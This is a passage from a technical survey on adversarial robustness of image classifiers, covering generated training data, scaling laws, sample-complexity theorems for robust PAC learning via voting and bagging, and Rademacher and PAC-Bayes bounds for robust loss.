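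A generator trained on the same 50,000 images adds no new observations. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every procedure that turns a sample into a classifier, including one that trains a generator first, so in the Gaussian model generated images couldn't bring the number of real samples needed below that bound. On CIFAR-10, generated images help a great deal, so the 50,000 images must contain much more information about robust classification than adversarial training alone extracted in the original 47% result.

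One possible reason is that a diffusion model's design builds in useful assumptions about images, a kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues had named as a way around their bound. Another is that a network can't easily memorise millions of images. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic random images can improve robustness, which fits the second explanation better.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent further gains from training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

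### Scaling laws for adversarial training

With unlimited generated images, the remaining constraint is computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the test loss under attack with

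loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B and E both depend on image quality. (They fitted the TRADES loss, not the robust loss alone.)

For good images, the fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases. Earlier networks were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' best one reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same computation, almost a point higher. The largest run in the study that made the fit reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy.

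The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current at the time. The best network in the study took a little over 10^21 operations, so this estimate extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude.

To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like something else. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the fitted limit. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

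The sample was only three people from one research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. Still, the study shows that the usual definition of robust loss counts some reasonable answers as errors, because a perturbation of ε = 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a small picture shows.

### The best robust accuracy as of 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network on each benchmark and the best ordinary accuracy of any network.

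| Benchmark and ε | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three robust networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a robust network after training. The newest entry on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so these figures may not reflect later progress.

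On CIFAR-10, the most robust network loses 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and without an attack it is about 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the same two gaps are 30 and 21 points. The comparison with the best ordinary networks is somewhat unfair, because some of them trained on huge outside datasets, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

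## Is the robust loss harder to learn in general?

In the Gaussian model, learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an accurate one, but that result concerns one kind of distribution. Learning theorists usually want to know how many examples are enough for every distribution. In 2019, the best known bound on that number was exponentially larger for the robust loss than for average loss. Two papers from August and September 2026 proved that the numbers for the two losses match up to a constant factor, as long as the learner may output a majority vote of many models instead of a single model.

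### Guarantees for every distribution

The standard framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner is given a class of binary classifiers and n examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has to output a classifier whose loss is at most τ above the lowest loss in the class. The same n must be enough for every distribution.

For average loss, theorists know the answer. Let d be the VC dimension of the class (not the number of input coordinates, as in the Gaussian model). Learning is possible if and only if d is finite. If some classifier in the class has zero loss, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant,

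(d + ln(1/δ)) / τ

If there is no such classifier, τ² replaces τ. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, the two expressions give about 1,300 and 130,000 training examples. Choosing the classifier with the lowest training loss needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples, so there is little reason to consider classifiers outside the class.

In the robust version, the learner also knows each input's perturbation set, and the robust loss replaces the average loss throughout. The natural method is then RERM, which picks the classifier in the class with the lowest robust training loss. Adversarial training approximates RERM.

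### A class that no proper learner can learn

A proper learner, such as RERM, has to output a classifier from the class it is learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has.

Suppose 3n inputs are far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap, and the correct label is +1 everywhere. Each classifier in the class labels all 3n inputs correctly, but it has n weak inputs and labels one perturbation of each as −1. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n weak inputs, and no two classifiers label the same point −1.

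The VC dimension is at most 1 because the class can't label any two points in all four ways. That would take one classifier that gives −1 to both points and another that gives −1 only to the first, but no two classifiers in the class give −1 to the same point.

Now pick 2n of the 3n inputs at random and draw the examples uniformly from those. One classifier in the class has its weak inputs among the n that were left out, so its robust loss is zero. The learner has to find it from n examples, which reveal at most n of the 2n inputs. Any classifier the learner outputs has n weak inputs. It can choose one whose weak inputs are all unseen, but each unseen input is among the 2n with probability at least one half. On average, at least n/2 of the 2n inputs are weak, so the expected robust loss is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues then combined these constructions for every n into a single class,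 still of VC dimension 1, so no number of examples is enough.

In the construction for a given n, average loss is easy to minimise because every classifier in the class is right on every unperturbed input. Robust learning is also easy if the learner may output a classifier outside the class, such as the one that always answers +1, which has zero robust loss. A majority vote of any three classifiers from the class also always answers +1, since at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

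The impossibility result depends on perturbation sets of unlimited size. If each set contains at most k inputs, RERM works, with about d·log k in place of d in the sample bound. For CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, k can be 17^3072, whose base-2 logarithm is about 12,600. Proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k, as Montasser and colleagues note. The result therefore doesn't rule out proper learning on digital images, but proper learning may need far more training examples. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of practical neural networks has this problem.

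### The first improper learner

An improper learner may output a classifier outside the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any choice of perturbation sets. When the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, their method works as follows.

1. Run RERM on small subsets of the training data, each with a number of examples proportional to d.
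2. Combine the resulting models by boosting, which keeps adding models that do well where the earlier ones did badly. Stop when a clear majority is right at every perturbation of every training example.
3. Keep a small random selection of these models whose vote is still right at all those perturbations.

The final vote depends on only k of the n training examples, so the others can serve as a kind of test set. For a fixed choice of k examples, the chance that the vote has a robust loss above τ and still makes no robust mistake on the other n − k is below (1 − τ)^(n−k). There are at most n^k choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust loss is therefore at most

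(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because the robust zero-one loss is still either 0 or 1 for each example. But k can be very large. It is about d times the number of models in the vote, which is proportional to the dual VC dimension, d′.

The dual VC dimension, d′, swaps the roles of points and classifiers in the VC dimension. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. For straight lines in the plane it is 2. Two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern, but three lines make at most seven regions, too few for the eight possible patterns. When d′ is small, a few models chosen at random from a large collection are enough to approximate the collection's vote at every input at once.

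In the worst case, d′ is 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound contains d·d′ ≈ 20,000 where the bound for average loss contains 10. For many natural classes, d′ is much smaller. It is about equal to d for linear classifiers and at most polynomial in d for networks of threshold units. The method was also impractical, since it needed about n^d runs of RERM.

### Why a vote can succeed where each model fails

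*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed d′ from the number of examples needed, using a much simpler algorithm. It uses bagging (Breiman, 1996), in which many models trained on resampled data vote on each prediction. For each model, the algorithm picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the vote has a robust loss of at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

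Suppose 100 models each fail at one perturbation of an image, and no two fail at the same one. Every model has a robust loss of 1 on this image. But at any perturbation at least 99 of the models are right, so their majority vote has a robust loss of 0. The vote fails only if at least half of the models are wrong at the same perturbation.

So a vote's robustness depends on the largest share of models that are wrong at any one perturbation. Montasser bounds this share by reducing the problem to one with average loss. For each input x, let φ(x) be the perturbation that the largest share of models get wrong, where the share is over all the models that RERM could produce from random samples. (If no perturbation attains the maximum, take one that comes close.) This choice depends on the distribution but not on any one model or sample, so replacing every x with φ(x) gives an ordinary learning problem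 with VC dimension at most d. RERM's model is right at every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x), so it fits the new training data exactly. The theory of average loss then guarantees that the share is small for most inputs.

The same argument fails for a single model. Its adversary picks the perturbation after seeing the model, so φ would change from one model to the next and the replaced inputs would not form one fixed learning problem. This difference is as large as possible in the class of VC dimension 1 above, because each model has many weak inputs but no two models share a weak point.

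### At most 60d leave-one-out mistakes

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result, using little more than counting. Its method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the n training examples and takes a majority vote of the 2^n resulting models. This is the same as keeping each example with probability one half and averaging over all outcomes.

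Suppose some classifier in the class is right at every perturbation of all n training examples. Leave out one example at a time, form the vote from the other n − 1, and test it on every perturbation of the example left out. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the vote fails on at most 60d of the examples, regardless of n.

For each failure i, let zᵢ be one perturbation at which the vote is wrong. Training a model on each subset of the full training set gives 2^n models. Half of them are trained without example i, and these are exactly the models that voted on it. Since the vote was wrong at zᵢ, at least half of these models are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2^n models.

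The models are therefore wrong at an average of at least q/4 of the q fixed perturbations, so at least 1/16 of the models are wrong at q/5 or more of them. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

Two facts limit how many such models there can be.

- The class can produce only a limited number of patterns of right and wrong answers at q fixed points. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. At least 2^n/16 models make q/5 or more mistakes, so at least 2^n/(16·(eq/d)^d) of them share a single pattern.
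- A model trained on example i is right at all its perturbations, including zᵢ. If a model is wrong at zᵢ, its subset must have left out example i. All the models that share the pattern therefore left out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that.

Putting the two together gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, which is smaller, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side grows only as a power of q. So q is at most 60d.

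The proof uses the perturbation sets only to choose each zᵢ. After that, it involves q ordinary points, so the argument is the same whether each set contains two inputs or infinitely many.

A fresh example is statistically no different from one left out of the training set, so the expected robust loss of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. With d = 10 and n = 50,000, this bound is 1.2%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri form votes from the first n/4 examples, the first n/4 + 1 and so on, then take a majority of those votes.

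### When no classifier is perfectly robust

Usually no classifier in the class has zero robust loss. RERM then makes mistakes on some of its own training examples, so we can no longer conclude from a mistake at zᵢ that the subset left out example i. A fixed majority rule is also too crude, because it doesn't take into account how close the vote was.

Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of models that vote for each label. They average these shares over votes formed from the first n/3 examples up to nearly the first 2n/3, and use the last third of the data to choose the cut-off between the labels with the lowest robust loss. If R_best is the lowest robust loss in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

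robust loss ≤ R_best + C·( √(R_best·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n )

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. Take d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, and leave out C. If R_best is zero, the excess is about 0.03 percentage points. If R_best is 25%, roughly the robust error of the best CIFAR-10 networks, the excess is about 0.8 points.

No learner can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. When each perturbation set contains only the original input, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning, so the known lower bounds for average loss apply. Montasser's bound for the imperfect case has an extra factor of (ln n)² in the main term under the square root because it relies on an older reduction to the perfect case.

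### How many models the vote needs

The full vote over 2^n subsets is impossible to compute, but a vote over a random selection of subsets approximates it. The number of models needed is again proportional to d′, plus a logarithmic term, so the number of models may now be exponential instead of the number of examples. Unlike the models in the 2019 boosting method, these don't depend on one another, so they can all be trained at the same time.

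A learner that can use the class only by running RERM needs at least d′ runs in the worst case. For any d and any number of training examples, Montasser constructed a family of classes with d′ = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that every learner of this kind that makes fewer than d′ runs fails on some class in the family. For that class, there is a distribution with a perfectly robust classifier on which the learner's robust loss exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

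In this construction, for any collection of fewer than d′ models, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels, and each model in the collection gives both inputs the same label. Combining the models therefore can't show which input should get which label. The construction repeats this situation in many separate blocks. Most of these blocks don't appear in the training data, so the training examples don't show the correct labels for them either.

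Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved in 2026 that, for average loss, a vote of three independently trained models achieves the optimal rate. A robust vote can need far more models because it has to be right at every perturbation at once. With d = 20, it needs about 2.1 million in the worst case.

### How this fits with the Gaussian model

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning requires no more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Schmidt and colleagues proved that it does require more in the Gaussian model. Both are right, because the number of examples needed in the worst case doesn't determine how many are needed for an easier distribution.

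Linear classifiers w·x on 3,072 coordinates have VC dimension 3,072, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires thousands of examples for either loss. In the Gaussian model, far fewer are enough, with one example giving a low average loss and about 55 giving a low robust loss. The Gaussian classes are unusually easy to learn for average loss, and part of that advantage is lost under attack. Voting can't recover it, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm.

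Robust learning can also be much easier than the worst case. Suppose the class contains all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, and an adversary can replace any input with any other. The VC dimension is infinite, so no algorithm can learn this class for average loss. But only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and if one of them is perfect, a single example reveals which. Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that a finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. An exact formula for a given class and perturbation set would have to cover both this case and the Gaussian one. Hanneke and Shaeiri list a simpler characterisation of that kind as an open problem.

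### Asking for slightly less

Before 2026, theorists had looked for easier versions of the problem that a simpler learner could solve. One is learning with tolerance. The learner's loss is measured under changes of size r, but it only has to come close to the lowest loss that any predictor in the class achieves under slightly larger changes, of size (1 + γ)r. If r is 8 brightness levels and γ is 0.1, the larger changes are 8.8 levels.

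Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, proved that even with tolerance, no proper learner can learn some classes of VC dimension 1. But a single run of RERM is enough if the learner then smooths the result. When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust to perturbations of size (1 + γ)r, their method trains a classifier h by RERM with perturbations of that size. It then gives a new input z the majority label that h assigns within distance γr of z.

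If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within distance r of x, then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the large ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x, so h is wrong on a noticeable fraction of the large ball, and a finite set of test points there is enough to detect this. Isolated errors, which caused the difficulty in the class of VC dimension 1, no longer matter. The learner doesn't need to know the test points, because they appear only in the proof.

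For inputs with D coordinates, the small ball has (γ/(1 + γ))^D of the volume of the large one. The number of examples therefore grows as

d·(ln d + D·ln(1 + 1/γ))

up to smaller logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and 3,072 coordinates, the second term in the brackets is about 7,400. Montasser's theorem replaces the whole expression with d and needs no tolerance, but it may need many models. The smoothing method trains only one, and its output stays close to a classifier in the class.

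Another option is to change the loss. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) studies losses that depend on the share of perturbations a classifier gets wrong. A natural choice counts an example as an error only if this share exceeds a limit ρ, such as 1%. For every ρ below 1, there is still a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls.

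The difficulty comes from the jump in the loss at ρ. If the loss instead rises gradually, for example as the share divided by ρ up to a maximum of 1, minimising the training loss works for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed grows roughly as d/(ρτ)², so making ρ ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many examples. The proof uses the fact that the Rademacher complexity of an average over perturbations is at most the average of the Rademacher complexities, an inequality that has no equivalent for a maximum.

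However, these losses use random perturbations, and Sutton and colleagues found that networks resist random changes far better than changes chosen by an attacker. A network can therefore do well on a gradual loss with ρ = 1% and still fail under almost every attack.

### What the theorems leave open for neural networks

The 2026 bounds are vacuous for large networks, as VC bounds for average loss are. With 50,000 training examples, the bound 60d/n is below 1 only if the VC dimension d is at most 833. Zhang and colleagues' network fitted random labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which suggests a VC dimension of at least 50,000 and a bound of 60 or more. The theorems show that taking the worst case over perturbations increases the VC bound by at most a constant factor, but they don't explain why a particular network generalises well or badly.

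They also assume exact RERM. The counting proof requires every model to be correct on all perturbations of its own training examples. Under attack, Wu and colleagues' network was correct on only 84% of its training images, and the attack could have missed errors on some of those. The theorem for the imperfect case allows training errors, but it requires the lowest robust training loss in the class, which nobody can compute for a large network.

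The learner must also know the perturbation set, since RERM uses it. Ashtiani and colleagues call this a major drawback of the framework, because in practice nobody knows exactly which changes an adversary will make.

Most importantly, the guarantee covers a vote of models, not the single network that adversarial training produces. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition under which one model can replace the vote. For some number k, every vote of models from the class must have a single model in the class that agrees with the majority on all inputs where fewer than 1/k of the voting models dissent. A proper learner then needs about k·ln k times as many examples. The class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails can't have a finite k. A network class with a small k would have a guarantee for single networks, but the guarantee would still depend on the class's VC dimension.

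A single, much wider network could also compute the vote, with the separate models side by side and a final layer that counts their votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest on similar grounds that voting may be a form of overparameterisation, which means using more parameters than are needed to fit the data. They add that this does not establish a formal equivalence. The proofs rely on the models learning from different subsets of the data, and training the wide network directly on the robust loss would not force its parts to do this.

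Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting. A fair test would have to attack the networks' majority vote, because a perturbation that makes one network err may not change the vote. It would also have to compensate for smaller training sets, since binomial bagging trains each network on only about half of the images and robust accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data.

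Voting helps only if the networks fail at different perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on average loss, with no training examples in common, and the networks still shared many weak directions. Adversarially trained networks could behave differently. But if their weak perturbations overlap as much at the sizes that matter, a vote among them will fail at many of the same points as the individual networks.

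## Do capacity bounds for networks carry over to the robust loss?

VC bounds are too large to be useful for real networks under either loss, so theorists have also adapted bounds based on the size of a network's weights. Accounting for the worst case in the robust loss adds very little to these bounds. For CIFAR-10 images, it makes one of the main bounds about 3% larger, although the measured generalisation gap is more than five times as large for the robust loss as for the average loss.

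Some bounds carry over without a new proof. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for a fixed model's robust loss, so bounds that count models, or weight them by a prior, also cover the robust gap for any perturbation set. One example is the PAC-Bayes bound for a network with random noise in its weights. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) gives its robust version as a direct corollary. Bounds for a single network, which depend on how its output varies with its weights and inputs, are harder to extend.

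### Linear classifiers

With two labels, the robust loss replaces each margin y·f(x) with the lowest margin over the perturbation set. The standard Rademacher bound still applies, but it now depends on the complexity of these new functions. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) worked out how much more complex they are than the original functions for linear classifiers when every coordinate can change by up to ε.

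The worst-case margin is then y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying by random signs σᵢ and averaging over the n training examples gives

robust Rad = E[ max over w of ( w·v − ε·s·‖w‖₁ ) ]

where v is the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s is the average of the signs. Without the second term, this is the ordinary Rademacher complexity. When s happens to be negative, the second term rewards classifiers with a large ‖w‖₁. The typical size of s is 1/√n, and a weight vector of length at most W can have ‖w‖₁ as large as W√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The second term therefore adds at most εW√d/√n.

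The robust complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one. Flipping all the random signs turns v and s into −v and −s. If we use the w that maximises w·v for the original signs and −w for the flipped ones, the two ε terms cancel when we average the two cases, leaving the ordinary complexity. Choosing the best w for each set of signs gives at least this value. Yin and colleagues also proved that the √d term is unavoidable, up to a constant, if the only limit is on the length of w.

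If the limit is instead on the sum of the absolute weights, with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the extra term is at most εW/√n and doesn't depend on the dimension. Yin and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using only 1,000 training images for the linear classifiers to make the gap easy to see. Penalising the absolute weights reduced the robust generalisation error, and the robust gap grew with the input dimension.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to other ways of measuring perturbations. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the ordinary length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest absolute entry. If the weights have p-norm at most W and the perturbations have r-norm at most ε, the extra term is at most

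(εW / (2√n)) · max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p))

The robust loss adds no dependence on the dimension d when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. Limiting the Euclidean length of the weights (p = 2) is therefore enough when perturbations have limited length (r = 2), but it leaves a factor of √d when each pixel can change separately (r = ∞). For r = ∞, only a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values (p = 1) avoids this factor. The upper and lower bounds of Awasthi and colleagues differ by a factor of at most about 2.4.

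The factor of √d is less serious for images than it looks, because the length of an image also grows as √d. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has length 0.5√3072, or about 28. With ε = 8/255 and a limit on the length of w, the extra term is less than 5% of the ordinary complexity.

### Why the usual proofs stall for networks

A standard proof of capacity bounds for networks removes one layer at a time, starting with the last, until only a linear classifier is left. With common activation functions, a layer whose weights have norm at most M multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 2M. Every step evaluates the functions at the same training inputs.

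With the robust loss, each network has its own worst inputs, and removing a layer changes them. Suppose the lower layers pass on an input between −1 and 1 unchanged, the last layer multiplies it by a weight, and the correct label is +1. The worst input is −1 if the weight is 1, and 1 if the weight is −1. After the proof removes the last layer, the formula still contains the worst inputs for the whole network. The robust complexity of the smaller network requires the worst inputs for that network, so the proof can't go on to remove the next layer.

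PAC-Bayes proofs for single networks have a similar problem. They add a little noise to the weights and bound how much the output changes at a given input. Under attack, the noise can also move the worst input to a distant part of the perturbation set, so the change in the output is harder to bound.

Early work avoided the maximum by replacing the robust loss with a surrogate. Yin and colleagues used a surrogate that is never lower than the robust loss and can be computed in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. They proved a bound for it with no explicit dependence on dimension, provided the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer is limited. Khim and Loh used a different surrogate in 2018. These results bound the robust loss on new examples by the surrogate's training loss plus a complexity term. The surrogate's training loss can be high even when the robust training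 loss is zero, so the results don't bound the robust generalisation gap.

Another approach replaces the maximum with the output of one known attack. Farnia and colleagues did this in 2018 with a PAC-Bayes bound, and Gao and Wang in 2021 with covering numbers. For gradient attacks, both had to assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input always has norm at least some κ > 0, and their bounds become infinite as κ goes to zero. These bounds are poorly suited to networks trained with cross-entropy, because the gradient is close to zero wherever the network is confidently right.

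### Comparing two networks at one input

If the losses of two networks differ by at most 0.01 at every point of U(x), their maxima over U(x) also differ by at most 0.01, even if those maxima occur at distant points. To see why, suppose one network's highest loss is 0.9, at x₁, and the other's is 0.6, at x₂. The second network's loss at x₁ is then at most 0.6, so the two losses differ at x₁ by at least 0.3, the difference between their maxima.

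Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, call the point of comparison an intermediate adversarial example. They combined it with a covering argument, which picks a finite set of networks so that every network in the class is close to one of them. The fewer networks this takes, the smaller the Rademacher complexity. Earlier covers approximated the outputs of each layer on fixed inputs. This one approximates the weights themselves, so it works for any input. For changes of Euclidean length at most ε, the result is

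robust Rad ≤ constant × (B + ε) · width · √(depth · log depth) · M₁M₂…M_depth / √n

Here B is the greatest length of any training input, and M_j is an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

The bound has a factor of width because covering the weights makes it depend on how many there are. In 2018, Golowich and colleagues proved an ordinary bound with the same product of norms but only √depth in front. For a network 512 units wide, the robust bound is therefore more than 512 times as large. Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound, for a suitable activation function and dataset, that contains B + ε and the product of norms but neither width nor depth. The disadvantage of the robust loss may therefore not actually grow with width.

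The PAC-Bayes version has no such mismatch with its ordinary counterpart. In the 2023 paper, Xiao and colleagues proved that, leaving out logarithms,

robust loss ≤ share of training examples with worst-case margin below γ
 + constant × ((B + ε) · depth · √width / (γ√n)) × (product of the layers' norms) × √(Σ (Frobenius norm / norm)²)

where a layer's norm is again the most it can stretch a vector, and the sum runs over the layers. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary bound that Neyshabur and colleagues had proved in 2017. The robust proof has four steps.

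1. Add random noise to the weights, small enough that with probability at least one half it changes the margin by less than γ/2 at every input of length up to B + ε.
2. Every perturbed input has length at most B + ε. By the inequality above, the worst-case margin therefore also changes by less than γ/2.
3. If the original network fails somewhere in U(x), the noisy one has a worst-case margin below γ/2 there. If the noisy network has a worst-case margin below γ/2 on a training example, the original one has a worst-case margin below γ.
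4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy network. The price is the size of the weights relative to the noise.

Inputs with larger norm require smaller noise, and ε enters the bound only through this requirement. The proof works because a margin is a single number. Farnia and colleagues had tried to control the network's whole list of class scores, for which the inequality isn't available.

The method also works for simple residual networks, in which each layer adds its input to its output, with each layer's norm replaced by the norm plus 1. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extended the bound to correlated noise in the weights and used the result to design a penalty on those correlations. The penalty improved robustness in the paper's experiments.

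### What the bound predicts for CIFAR-10

A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 1.74. The longest possible image, with every value equal to 1, has length 55.4. Replacing B with B + ε therefore increases the bound by about 3%. For an image of length 28, the increase is about 6%.

Xiao and colleagues also proved a version for arbitrary perturbation sets, in which the length of the longest perturbed input replaces B + ε. If the adversary has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, that length is at most 55.4, even if the adversary can replace the image with any other image. The bound wouldn't guarantee a low robust loss against such an adversary, because it compares the robust loss with the share of training examples that have a small worst-case margin, and a huge perturbation set would make nearly all of those margins negative.

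The table gives gaps and bounds that Xiao and colleagues measured on VGG-19, an image network with 19 layers. Each row compares an ordinarily trained network, scored on average loss, with an adversarially trained one, scored on robust loss. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

| Dataset | Gap, average loss | Gap, robust loss | Bound, average loss | Bound, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 9.67% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
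| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 51.41% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 78.82% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

On CIFAR-10, the robust gap is 5.6 times the ordinary one and the robust bound is 45 times the ordinary bound. Since ε accounts for only about 3%, nearly all of the increase in the bound comes from larger weights or smaller margins. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and don't explain poor robust generalisation. They think the weights are the likely cause.

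The bounds don't predict how much worse the robust gap will be, though. Switching to the robust loss multiplies the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, 45 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100. The measured gap grows in the opposite order, by factors of 8.6, 5.6 and 3.3 respectively, partly because a gap can't exceed 100% and so has less room to grow on the harder datasets.

### Larger weights and smaller margins

In the 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues measured weights and margins in 88 VGG networks. They divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the 5th-percentile margin on the training examples. For the adversarially trained networks, they measured the margin on attacked images. Dividing by the margin cancels the effect of rescaling the weights. Adversarial training consistently gave larger norms, smaller margins and a larger ratio.

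They also found that an ordinarily trained VGG-19 had a gap of 10.45% in average loss on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained one had gaps of 26.34% in average loss and 58.90% in robust loss. Larger weights could explain the increase from 10.45% to 26.34%, since the networks differ. They can't explain the increase from 26.34% to 58.90%, because both of those gaps come from the same network with the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute that increase to the part of their bound that doesn't depend on training, which contains ε and the width. But ε adds only about 3% to the bound, and the factor of width may come only from the proof. Within these bounds, the most plausible remaining explanation is the margin, which an attack lowers without changing the weights.

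The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows how much the margin can matter. With 3,072 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 4 and ε = 1/2, the ideal linear classifier, scaled to have a weight vector of length 1, has margins that average 55.4 with a standard deviation of 4. The attack lowers each margin by 27.7. A margin threshold γ of 45 for the average loss and 17 for the robust loss leaves fewer than 1% of examples below it. The Rademacher complexity rises by only 6%, from about 229/√n to 242/√n. But the complexity term of the margin bound drops below 1 after about 100 examples for the average loss and about 800 for the robust loss. This difference is almost entirely due to the smaller margin. Both sample sizes are far larger than this model requires, which is one example for the average loss and ten for the robust loss.

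If large weights cause the robust gap, weight decay should shrink it. Xiao and colleagues found that it did, with the smallest gaps at decay settings between 0.003 and 0.007, but training error rose. The 5th-percentile margin was negative from 0.006 upwards, and at 0.009 the network failed to learn, with 90% error on both training and test images. The best robust accuracy came at a much weaker setting, 0.0005, where the gap was larger. Even the smallest product of norms they reached with adversarial training, 6.0 × 10¹², was about three times the 1.9 × 10¹² of ordinary training.

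Their explanation is that networks with small weights can't fit the perturbed training images. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' theorem that fitting such images requires a larger Lipschitz constant. The explanation also means a small gap isn't a sensible goal in itself, because a network that fails equally on training and test images has no gap.

### All functions with a limited slope

*Does Order Matter* proves that, for the squared loss (f(x) − y)² and one very large class of functions, the robust loss at most doubles the complexity, whatever the size of the perturbations. The class consists of all functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most L.

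For each function f, let f⁺(x) be its highest value within distance ε of x and f⁻(x) its lowest. These two envelopes also have Lipschitz constant at most L. If x moves by some distance, every point of the ball around it moves by the same distance, so the highest and lowest values change by at most L times that distance. The squared loss is largest when f is as far above or as far below y as possible, so

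robust loss at (x, y) = max( (f⁺(x) − y)², (f⁻(x) − y)² )

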